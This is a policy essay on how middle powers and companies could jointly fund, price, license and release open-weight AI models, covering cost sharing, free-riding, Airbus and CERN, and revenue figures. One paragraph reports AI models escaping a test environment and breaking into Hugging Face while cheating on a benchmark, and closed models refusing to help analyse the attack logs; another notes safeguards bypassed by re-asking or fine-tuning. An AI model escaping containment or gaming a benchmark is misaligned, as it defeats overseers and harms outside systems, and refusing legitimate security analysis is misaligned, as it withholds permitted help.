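Under Nvidia's published plan, Nvidia and Mistral engineers build a base model together on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service. The members contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge, mainly for post-training and later development. Nvidia promised to share the model openly and base its own Nemotron 4 models on it.

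It is unclear whether the joint model had been released by early December 2026. Mistral Large 4 is a separate model, and in September AI Singapore's newest version was still based on Nemotron 3. It is also unclear who owns the joint model's weights. Once a model is public, ownership matters less to people who only want to run it, but the owner still chooses the licence and the release date. Nvidia will probably have the most say over those choices, because it supplies the computing and plans to build its own products on the model.

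The members take little financial risk. Sarvam, for example, could provide tests in Indian languages and get a base model that handles those languages better, without paying for a large training run. But if Nvidia lost interest, the members would have only the weights it had already released and no cluster to train the next model on. A middle-power government that relied on the coalition would therefore depend on Nvidia's continued commercial interest in open models.

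Two companies can also agree on a design much faster than 20 institutions can, but whether the coalition has been faster depends on when it releases its model.

### What contributors share, and where they stop

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. The developers described collaborating on models, data, software, evaluation, computing and the community around a project. A small, selected group usually does the early work, and many more people join after release. With only 17 interviews, the study can't establish how common each kind of collaboration is.

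The pattern depends on who can get access, how much expertise the work takes, whether people can divide it, and who controls it. Work on data and tests suits volunteers on nearly all these counts. Someone who speaks Basque can write fifty test questions in an evening, and a bad question does little damage. A large training run has to work as a whole, and one bad setting can waste weeks of computing. Few people have the experience to choose those settings, and a supercomputing centre will not give an account to everyone who volunteers.

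OpenEuroLLM's first year follows this pattern. The partners built a common catalogue of training data and put copies on three supercomputers so that each team did not have to collect and store its own. With outside groups, they made MixtureVitae, a large data set of permissively licensed text, and generated extra text for languages that have little. They also trained small reference models so that other developers could compare their own methods. Governments could pay for shared data and tests like these without agreeing on a joint model. National companies and developers that adapt foreign models could also use them.

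Some projects do open the earlier stages, as BigScience and the volunteer group EleutherAI did. A newer project, Marin, runs model development like an open-source software project. Its developers work in public from the first day, and anyone can propose changes for others to review.

Releasing a model brings more users, but few help maintain it. According to earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review, 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Users adapt or test a new model and soon move on to a newer one. They tend to ask for documentation and support instead of contributing improvements. A consortium therefore can't count on outsiders to keep its model up to date. Project Tapestry's plan, in which partners send improvements back to a shared base model, would need much steadier commitment than these users show.

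### Distance from the frontier, speed and cost

Since BLOOM, public projects have fallen further behind the largest training runs. The table compares each model with the largest run that outsiders had estimated by then. For BLOOM, that was Google's PaLM, estimated at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and for the other two it was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Model and release date | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of the largest run |
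|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | About a sixth |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | About an eightieth |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | About a thousandth |

Prelude's share would probably be lower if measured against newer training runs, because Grok 4 was more than a year old by then. Prelude took only slightly more computing than BLOOM had four years earlier. The consortium used it far better, training a model a twentieth of BLOOM's size on 27 times as much text, and the result fits on a single graphics card. But the leading companies also learned to use computing more effectively, and they increased the amount they used by a factor of hundreds.

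This is weak evidence that a pool would fail at the frontier, because none of these public projects had the money to try. Tan and colleagues expected OpenEuroLLM to struggle because it lacked capital and incentives to make a product. The long wait for chips and the release of a base model without an assistant fit that prediction, though Prelude's scores are better than one might expect from it.

BigScience took a little over a year from its first meetings to BLOOM, and OpenEuroLLM took nearly two. The Apertus team went from its first version to 1.5 in ten months. Mistral took the same time to go from Large 3 to Large 4, but it trained a new and much larger model from scratch. Apertus, the public project with the fewest institutions in charge, has kept closest to a company's pace. That supports proposals to start with a few partners, but late access to computing also explains part of OpenEuroLLM's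 delay, and a single large grant at the start would have reduced that delay.

Only OpenEuroLLM had several public funders sharing both the budget and the computing. France supplied the chips for BLOOM, Switzerland for Apertus, and Nvidia has promised them for its coalition. Even OpenEuroLLM has not ended duplication. Public money helped pay for three fully open European models with 8 or 9 billion weights: EuroLLM, Apertus and Prelude. The waste is small at a few million dollars per run, and three teams now know how to train a model, but the same duplication at Mistral's scale would cost far more.

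OpenEuroLLM has begun work on a model with 32 billion weights. Training it on the same 10 trillion tokens as Prelude would take about three and a half times as much computing. The consortium's existing grants could probably cover that, but the run would still use less than 1% as much computing as Grok 4's.

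## How partners would split the bill and who should receive the weights

OpenEuroLLM's whole budget for building models is €37.4 million. A pool would need billions of dollars a year to match frontier models, and its members would argue much harder over each country's share of the cost. They can't settle those shares without also deciding who gets the weights, because a government has little reason to pay for a model it will receive anyway.

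### Dividing one bill among unequal partners

Suppose partner A needs a model that costs $100 million to train, B needs one that costs $200 million and C needs one that costs $300 million. A might want to translate official documents, while C wants to write software. If each trains its own, they spend $600 million in total. If C's model can do all three jobs, they can train only that one and split the $300 million bill.

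The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such cases in 1953. Under this rule, the partners notionally join one at a time, and each pays whatever it adds to the total cost. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each partner's share is the average over all possible orders, of which there are six here. A pays $100 million in the two orders where it comes first and nothing in the other four, because an earlier partner has already paid for a larger model. Its share is therefore $33.3 million.

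There is a quicker way to get the same answer. All three partners need the first $100 million of the model, so they split it three ways. Only B and C need the second $100 million, and only C needs the third:

A = 100/3 ≈ 33.3

B = 100/3 + 100/2 ≈ 83.3

C = 100/3 + 100/2 + 100 ≈ 183.3

A saves $66.7 million compared with training alone, and B and C save $116.7 million each. No pair could do better by leaving together either. A and B would pay $200 million for a model that served them both, but under this rule they pay less than $117 million between them.

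| Rule, in millions of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Shapley shares | 33.3 | 83.3 | 183.3 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| By income, if A has 50%, B 30% and C 20% | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| By income, if A has 10%, B 30% and C 60% | 30 | 90 | 180 |

Equal shares are simple, but A would pay as much as it would alone, so it would have no reason to join. Splitting the bill by national income can be worse. If A is a rich country with modest needs, it would pay $150 million for a model it could have had on its own for $100 million. If C is the richest, the income shares are very close to the Shapley shares, so this rule works best when the wealthiest members also want the most capable model. Income is also easier to check than the size of model a country needs, which nobody can look up.

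That gives partners a reason to understate their needs under Shapley's rule. If B says that A's small model would be enough, B's share falls from $83.3 million to $33.3 million and C's rises to $233.3 million. C may accept this because it still saves money, and B then gets the large model while paying only a share of the small one's cost. The pool could prevent this by training several sizes and giving each partner only the size it paid for. But that works only if the weights stay private, because B can download the largest model once the pool publishes it, regardless of what B paid.

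The example also leaves out the cost of inference. A large model costs more to run, and if the extra cost comes to $70 million over the model's life, A would have done better with its own small model.

Contributions in kind are harder to price. The Oxford Blueprint would let members contribute chips, data or staff as well as money. Partners could value chips at their rental price, but a national newspaper archive has no such price. They could instead train small models with and without each country's data and credit the country with the improvement. The improvement would depend on which other data was already included, so they would have to average over different orders of adding the data, much as Shapley's rule does.

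### Who pays if everyone gets the weights

Tan and colleagues argue that frontier models are much like public goods such as highways, because one user's copy takes nothing away from another's and the productivity gains spread far beyond the developer. They conclude that private companies will supply too few open models, which gives governments a reason to fund them, though each government also has an incentive to leave the funding to others.

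Suppose five countries each value a joint model at $1 billion, and the model costs $2 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $400 million for a net gain of $600 million. But if the pool publishes the weights, a country that leaves saves its $400 million and still gets the model.

| Countries paying | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | Net gain of each country that left |
|---|---|---|---|
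| 5 | $400 million | $600 million | (none left) |
| 4 | $500 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 3 | $667 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion |

If two countries leave, the other three will still gain by paying. If a third leaves, the remaining two only break even, and any delay or dispute would be enough to make them stop. If a fourth leaves, the one remaining country would pay $2 billion for $1 billion of value.

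A group of three might therefore hold together, since each member knows that the project would probably end if it left. But all five countries would like to be one of the two that get the model for free, so each may wait for the others to commit. Waiting a year would be a serious setback because models go out of date in months.

The founders could agree that nobody pays unless all five countries sign, a condition some treaties use. Each country would then choose between a gain of $600 million and no model at all. But the threat to abandon the project is not very convincing, because if one country refused, the other four could still gain $500 million each by going ahead, and the country that refused would know that.

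Restricting the weights to members solves the problem more directly. A country that leaves saves $400 million but loses a model it values at $1 billion, so all five stay. The drawback is that a sixth country that values the model at only $100 million won't pay $400 million to join, so it goes without, even though giving it a copy would cost the members almost nothing. The members could sell it a cheaper licence instead.

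Early access lies between the two. Members get the weights first, and everyone else gets them some months later. A country will stay if the value it would miss by waiting is more than its $400 million share, or 40% of the total. If the model stays useful for a year and its value comes evenly over that year, members need a head start of about five months:

0.4 × 12 months = 4.8 months

The head start could be shorter if most of the value comes early, before better models appear. But a five-month delay would make the public version less attractive. If the joint model began four months behind the best closed models, as leading open models now do, it would be nine months behind by the time the public got it.

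These sums depend on how much the joint model adds to what countries can already download. If free Chinese models meet most of their needs and the joint model is worth only an extra $350 million to each country, the five together would spend $2 billion to get $1.75 billion of value, so they should not build it, whoever gets the weights. Foreign models that are free to download may therefore be a bigger threat to a pool than free-riding among its members.

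Some governments pay for models that everyone can use. Switzerland paid for Apertus, whose larger version took perhaps $10 million to $20 million of computing to pretrain. At that price, a country can justify the expense by the researchers it trains and the model it gets in its own languages, even if every other country gets a copy. Few middle powers would consider those benefits enough if the model cost $2 billion.

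A pool can also offer members things that outsiders can't download, such as a vote on the training data, computing time, jobs in the laboratory and help with post-training. Computing time is the scarcest of these, and Belfield makes access to advanced chips the main incentive to join each of the international institutions he proposes. Middle powers don't control the supply of AI chips the way the United States does, so their offer would be weaker.

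Members also need rules for partners who fall behind on their payments. Garrido-Merchán applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation. She found that lasting arrangements have clear membership, penalties that start small, and rules that match what people take to what they contribute. Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons is unstable if members can take without contributing or carry burdens unrelated to their benefit. If penalties started small, a country that missed a payment might first lose its early access and later its vote. Unlike a pasture, a model doesn't wear out from overuse, but the people who maintain it, document it and collect its data can become overworked, and somebody has to keep paying them.

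### What the economics of joint research adds

So far the partners have been countries that want a model for their own use. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere also compete for customers, so each may worry that its research will help the other. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s.

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, imagine two identical firms. Each first chooses how much research to do, which lowers its production cost, and then how much to sell. Some of the saving leaks to the rival for nothing. If x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' research and β is the share that leaks, the first firm's unit cost is:

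A − x₁ − βx₂

A is the cost before any research. Research gets steadily more expensive, so doubling x costs four times as much. Once both firms have chosen their sales, the first firm's profit before research costs rises and falls with the square of:

(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂

Here, a is the highest price any customer would pay. The last term shows how the rival's research affects the first firm. If less than half of that research leaks, 2β − 1 is negative and the research hurts the first firm, because the rival gains an advantage and takes customers. The term is positive if more than half leaks, and the rival's research is then good for both firms.

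Firms that decide together how much research to do consider its effect on each other, which firms deciding separately ignore. They therefore do less research when it mainly hurts the partner and more when it mainly helps. The table uses a − A = 10 and sets the constant for how fast prices fall as sales rise to 1 and the constant for how fast research gets more expensive to 2.

| Share that leaks | Research spending per firm, decided separately | Research spending per firm, decided jointly |
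|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 9.8 |

When 80% leaks, joint decisions triple the spending. When only 20% leaks, they reduce it, so the common worry that partners will use cooperation as an excuse to do less is justified.

The firms in this version still compete for customers. If they also agree on how much to sell, they do even more research, but they restrict sales and keep prices high. When leaks are large, the best of these three arrangements for customers is the one in which firms cooperate on research and compete on products. This supports plans in which partners share a base model and sell their own versions of it. A competition authority would still need to check that the partners did not use joint research meetings to discuss prices.

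Kamien, Muller and Zang found in 1992 that firms that decide research budgets together and share their results have higher profits and charge lower prices than firms that do only one or neither, as Kamien and Zang summarise in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993). A pool that agreed on a joint budget but let members hide their training methods would miss part of the benefit.

Kamien and Zang show that two competing ventures sometimes give customers lower prices than one. A European pool and an Asian pool might keep each other efficient. But if matching the frontier costs $6 billion a year, splitting five members into two groups would raise each country's bill from $1.2 billion to $2 billion in the group of three and $3 billion in the group of two.

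The assumption of large leaks fits AI developers well, given how quickly rivals copied OpenAI's reasoning models and how much they can learn through distillation. In a correction to the original paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that general research leaks more than work on specific products, and that standardised products make results easier to use. Pretraining is general research, and most language models have similar designs. A company's post-training for one bank's software probably leaks much less, so the case for doing that work jointly is weaker.

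Other assumptions of the 1988 model fit open-weight AI less well. Its firms compete over how much to sell, while anyone can host an open-weight model and undercut other hosts on price. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) find that when firms compete on price, the leak has to be larger before cooperation raises research spending. The 1988 model also leaves out the large one-off cost of training, so it understates the case for pooling, since partners save money by training once even if they learn nothing from each other.

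A more serious problem is that the model includes no firms outside the pool. American and Chinese laboratories can also read a pool's papers and use its weights. Members who make decisions jointly consider the benefits to one another, but have no reason to consider the benefits to OpenAI or DeepSeek. The theory therefore supports sharing freely inside the pool, but offers much less support for publishing everything.

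### Airbus: shared work, hidden costs

Supporters of a joint model often cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, because both brought governments together for decades, but the two divided their costs in very different ways.

France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build the first Airbus aircraft, the A300. The partner companies owned the consortium and also made parts for it. From 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9%, British Aerospace held 20% and Spain's CASA held 4.2%, and they divided the work in roughly the same proportions. According to Tan and colleagues, France took avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Governments lent money to develop new aircraft, and the companies repaid it from sales.

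The British government withdrew from the Airbus project in 1969, before the A300 flew. A British company, Hawker Siddeley, kept making the wings with financial help from West Germany, and Britain rejoined as a full partner ten years later, once airlines were buying the aircraft. Britain therefore avoided much of the early risk and still got a large share of the work. An AI pool would need an entry fee for latecomers, or every government would have a reason to wait for others to join first.

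Dividing the work among the Airbus partners also caused problems. Each company negotiated a price for its parts and kept its real costs from the others, so nobody could see what a whole aircraft cost. The partners did not move the business into a single company until 2001, and even then the factories did not always coordinate well. In 2006, wiring made in Hamburg for the giant A380 did not fit when it reached Toulouse, partly because the two sites used different versions of their design software. Deliveries slipped by about two years. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251, mainly because airlines preferred smaller aircraft. Tan and colleagues count the A380 as a failure but still consider Airbus one of the most successful cases of coordinated industrial policy.

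### CERN: public results, one machine

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Members pay in proportion to national income, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget. Each country has one vote regardless of how much it pays. CERN buys equipment by competitive tender but gives some preference to companies from countries that have won few contracts. Members therefore get part of their money back as work for their companies, without a fixed quota.

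This has not prevented disputes over money. Spain left in 1969 and did not return until 1983. When members debated the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, Germany and Britain withheld their approval until France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, agreed to pay extra. In 2001 CERN found that the collider would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. The collider started in September 2008, but an electrical fault nine days later shut it down for over a year.

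CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so a country could learn about new particles without paying. Countries pay anyway because they want their scientists to help run experiments and their companies to win contracts. The United States is not a member, but it contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors so that American physicists could work on them. This is the best evidence that an open project can attract money from countries that could have waited for the results.

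CERN is weaker evidence that countries would share the cost of an open AI model, because physicists who want to design the next collider experiment have to join one. Using an AI model requires only the weights, so a pool that published them would give nonmembers the model itself as well as the research results. Countries that wanted their researchers to learn how to train models would still have a reason to join, as at CERN, but countries that only wanted to use the model would not.

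Both comparisons are harder to apply to AI because models are replaced much sooner than aircraft or colliders. Airbus has made versions of its A320 since the 1980s, and the collider is still central to CERN's work more than 30 years after members approved it. Mistral replaced Large 3 with Large 4 after ten months. A $2 billion development bill works out at about $5.6 million a month for an aircraft that earns money for 30 years, but $200 million a month for a model that lasts ten months. Delays also matter more in AI. CERN could survive a year of repairs, but an AI laboratory that lost a year would miss a whole generation of models.

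Because models have short lives, the partners also have to negotiate repeatedly, which could wear them out but gives them some power over free-riders. A country that skips one payment could lose access to the next model within a year, while an Airbus partner might have waited a decade for the next aircraft. The threat of losing access works only if the next model is not public.

Pretraining is also hard to divide between countries. Britain could make wings while Germany made fuselages, but in pretraining every chip helps adjust the same set of weights, so no country can make its own piece and attach it at the end. Members could divide the data, the tests and the post-training, but one team, or several sites working together, would have to do the training run itself.

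### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Free-riding is one reason to restrict the weights, and safety is another. The argument over safety became much more intense in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation.

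On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's copy lists Mistral among them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Although the letter is about American leadership, Germany's SAP and Siemens, Japan's Sakana AI, and Cohere also signed it. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst wrote, "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it" (quoted in McLauchlan, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, 2026).

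The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But the signatories argue that a ban would be a mistake, for three main reasons. Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards if they can examine the weights. And closed models are not automatically safe, since thieves can steal them and relying on a few suppliers creates single points of failure.

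A recent attack gave supporters of open weights an example. In July, OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers. The incident also supports the case against open weights, because it shows what models can do when their developer loses control, and OpenAI could at least shut its own models down.

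Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In a reply on the company's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever asking for a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he rejected the claim that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that China would have to take part for this to work.

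Both sides have money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business to free ones. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong. Both sides oppose a general ban and want narrower legal remedies for improper distillation.

### What the tests show

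A closed developer can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw a model. Anthropic relied on this control when it suspended its strongest models in June. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. No government could have Apertus or Large 4 switched off like this, because their weights are open. People who worry about foreign control want open weights for this reason, though others see a danger of misuse.

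Safeguards inside an open model are easy to remove. Özcan and colleagues explain that users can train a model further at little cost until it stops refusing harmful requests, and that users sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident while adapting it. Licences offer little protection, since Meta's licence banned military use but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Recent models often need no such tampering. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested two Chinese open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without resistance, according to The Decoder, though it was much less skilled than the leading American models.

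AISI also ran capability tests, including a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Each GLM-5.2 attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

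The four-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity given earlier comes from these tests. It was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An open model at the frontier would remove that time.

### What a pool could do about release

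The American government's framework for testing advanced models before release is voluntary and exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The government may review open-weight models later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, listed what remained unclear. A pool of middle powers therefore can't simply copy an American rule.

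*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) accepts that open models have no "kill switch" but argues that an American ban would only leave the field to less safe Chinese models. It proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares.

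Middle powers could use the same method on a smaller scale. It would tie public money to both openness and safety, which Canada's deal with Cohere does not do. Developers would still have to raise the money for training first, and countries outside the agreement would still get the model for free.

Özcan and colleagues propose basing each release decision on tests of the model, with more access to safer models and less to dangerous ones. Nobody has agreed on the standards yet. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they can do little afterwards. A pool might be better able than a company to base release on test results. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to the international network of AI safety institutes that Belfield describes, and their experts could test a joint model before the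 pool's members voted on release. Those governments would have paid for the model and would want it to pass, so outside testers should take part too.

The most useful way to judge the risk of publishing the joint model is to compare it with the best open model already available. If it is no better at hacking or biology than Kimi K3, publishing it gives attackers little they don't already have. This is true of every public model that middle-power consortia have released so far, and probably of any that a pool could afford with less than about $1 billion a year. For these models, the benefits to researchers and small countries seem much larger than the added risk.

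A frontier model needs more caution, and early access for members would improve safety as well as discourage free-riding. The five-month head start that kept all five countries paying in the earlier example is about as long as AISI's preparation time. Members could use those months to let hospitals, banks and software makers find their own weaknesses before everyone received the weights. Until then, members would have to protect every copy from theft, because a single leak would end the head start and the preparation. They would also need rules for companies that are sold. AMD bought Finland's Silo AI after Silo had used publicly funded European supercomputers, and a similar purchase could take a member's copy of the weights outside the pool.

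If Amodei is right that defences against biological weapons take years to develop, delaying release by a few months would do little to reduce the risk. If a joint model could seriously help someone with such weapons, the partners would have to remove that ability in a way that further training could not easily restore, or keep the weights private.

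## How open releases change prices and revenues

A group of governments can fund an open model with taxes and choose not to recover the cost. A company needs revenue from customers to cover the cost of training, but once it publishes the weights, other companies can sell those customers the same model.

### Why the price falls

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a host, a company that runs models on its own chips and usually charges by the million tokens. A host pays for chips, electricity and staff, but not for training. If one host charges much more than its costs, another can offer the same model for less, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of inference. The developer has to match that price even though it is the only seller that also has to pay for training.

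Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per million tokens to serve. Customers buy 10 trillion tokens a month for ten months, until a better model replaces it. While the weights are private, the developer charges $3 per million tokens, a mark-up of $2, and earns $20 million a month above its serving costs. Once the weights are public, hosts bring the price down to $1.10. If the developer keeps half the customers, it earns $0.5 million a month above its serving costs.

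| When the developer publishes the weights | Earned above serving costs in ten months | Left after paying for training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $200 million | $100 million |
| Immediately | $5 million | −$95 million |
| After 23 days | $20 million | −$80 million |
| After five months | $102.5 million | $2.5 million |

If d is the delay in months, the developer breaks even when:

20d + 0.5 × (10 − d) = 100, so d ≈ 4.9 months

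Customers would prefer immediate release, which cuts their monthly bill from $30 million to $11 million. They would probably use the model more at the lower price.

The example assumes that the developer can charge $3 for ten months, which is realistic only if no rival model is nearly as good. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. If an open-weight Chinese model of the same quality already sells for $1.20, the developer can't charge much more than that, even for a closed model. It would then earn $20 million in ten months by keeping the weights private and $5 million by publishing them.

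Publishing therefore costs this developer only $15 million, compared with $195 million for one whose model has no rival. This helps explain why companies like Mistral publish their best models and Anthropic doesn't. It also fits Lambert's prediction that companies will release fewer models as they get closer to the frontier. But the developer with the Chinese rival can't recover its $100 million whether or not it publishes, so it has to earn money from something other than access to the model.

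### Mistral's three-week delay

Mistral opened a paid preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral had planned to publish them on 27 October. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) counted "open-weight" six times in the October announcement, when Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon".

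Three weeks of exclusive sales would not pay for much training, and the preview seems to have been more useful as a paid test. Mistral kept training the model while customers tried it. Some wanted more control over how long the model reasons, so Mistral added two lighter modes and made the heaviest one 50% more efficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

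Mistral has also cut its prices by about half. It now charges $0.70 per million tokens a customer sends and $2.10 per million the model writes. At the start of the preview, the list prices were $1.36 and $4.18, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

This looks like the price fall in the example, but competition among hosts of Large 4 probably did not cause it, because the licence lets Mistral decide who can sell access. Competition from other open models is a more likely cause, and the model may also have become cheaper to run.

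### Licences that keep other hosts out

Mistral offers Large 4 under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which is based on the very permissive MIT software licence. It lets people use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, including for profit. The main exception is that companies selling "Model as a Service", meaning hosted access that gives outsiders meaningful control over the model's inputs, need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4.

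A bank can run Large 4 for its own staff without paying Mistral. A software company can sell an invoice checker built on the model. A cloud company that wants to rent out the model itself has to negotiate with Mistral. It is unclear which terms apply to products such as a writing assistant that lets customers type almost anything, and KIberblick advises their makers to ask Mistral first.

Mistral has changed its licence terms with each of its last three large models. In 2024 it released the weights of Large 2 for research and non-commercial use, and businesses had to use its paid service (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial hosting. Large 4's terms are more restrictive than Large 3's but less restrictive than Large 2's.

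Cohere's licences have usually been stricter than Mistral's are now. It published Command R+ in 2024 and Command A in 2025 under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, so researchers could study the models freely but businesses needed a contract to use them.

| Model | A business running it for its own staff | A host selling access |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Needs Mistral's agreement | Needs Mistral's agreement |
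| Mistral Large 3 | Free | Free |
| Mistral Large 4 | Free, unless it also sells hosted models | Needs Mistral's agreement |
| Cohere Command A | Needs Cohere's agreement | Needs Cohere's agreement |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Free | Needs Moonshot's agreement once group revenue reaches $20 million |

Cohere's approach protects more revenue because Cohere can charge a bank that wants to run Command A on its own computers. Mistral gives up that payment and hopes to sell the bank something else. In return, more people try Mistral's model and build on it, which matters more for a company competing with free Chinese models.

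Moonshot's revenue threshold lets small hosts compete freely, while Mistral's rule applies to hosts of every size, including European cloud companies that might otherwise have been its allies. If Mistral allows only a few hosts, it can keep some of the mark-up that open release would normally remove. The public then benefits less from cheap copies, and that benefit was one of the main arguments for spending public money on open models.

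### What developers sell instead

The hardware needed to run Large 4 also protects Mistral's sales. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost about $23,000 a month at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. Mistral charges an average of about $1 per million tokens if four-fifths of a customer's tokens are input. The customer would therefore have to use more than 23 billion tokens a month before running the model itself became cheaper, or about half that with the compressed version, which fits on four chips. Most businesses use far less. Those that do run the model themselves probably care more about keeping data private than about price.

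Mistral can therefore earn money from hosting even when the weights are free. VentureBeat reports that the company is adding a 10-megawatt site near Paris for inference. By owning its chips, Mistral avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin but takes the risk that the chips sit idle. It has reduced that risk with the European Compute Units described earlier, which commit large customers in advance.

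Mistral AI also keeps some products closed. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists several models with no public weights, including Codestral, which writes code, and says customers may not make commercial use of the published weights of Voxtral TTS, a speech model. A company can give away a general model and charge for specialised ones, much as some software companies charge only for the business edition of a free program.

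Developers can also earn income from custom training, because a customer that holds the weights may not know how to train them further, and the model's makers have an advantage in doing so. Mistral sells software called Forge for this work, along with its engineers' time. The American consultancy Booz Allen says it can customise Large 4 for clients with strict rules on where data may be kept. Mistral published that endorsement, so it is better evidence of what customers want than of how well the model works.

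Public bodies buy this kind of help too. Mistral told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that its customers included the French government's digital directorate, the state employment agency France Travail and Caisse des Dépôts. It said it gets about 30% of its revenue from France and 75% from Europe as a whole. Nolan later put the share from outside Europe at 40%, so either sales outside Europe have grown quickly or the two figures count different things. Government contracts are usually long and prestigious, but a developer that relies on them can lose a large part of its income after an election.

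Services are harder to expand than sales of access to a closed model, because twice as many custom projects need roughly twice as many engineers, while a closed model can serve twice as many customers with more chips and few extra staff. If a $1 million project costs $800,000 in salaries and computing, it leaves $200,000 for training the next model. Mistral would need 5,000 such projects to pay for $1 billion of research.

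### What Mistral and Cohere earn

Neither company is publicly listed, and the available figures come from company statements, press reports and estimates. None comes from audited accounts or gives a profit or loss.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's annualised revenue, February 2026 | Over $400 million | Its chief executive |
| Mistral's valuation, September 2026 | Over €21 billion (about $24 billion) | The company |
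| Cohere's annualised revenue | $240 million | An estimate by Sacra |
| Cohere's valuation, October 2026 | C$35.7 billion (about US$25 billion) | Press report |

PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* defines annualised revenue as the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, so Mistral sold a little over $33 million in one month. Its annualised revenue rose from $20 million a year earlier to over $400 million, though one unusually large contract can distort a figure based on a single month. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* gives the Cohere estimate and puts Mistral at $400 million, so both numbers probably date from early 2026.

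Mistral is aiming for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Other accounts describe the target as €1 billion of revenue, which is a different goal. If monthly sales rose steadily from $33 million in early 2026 to $83 million in December, the company would reach an annualised $1 billion but take in only about $700 million during the year.

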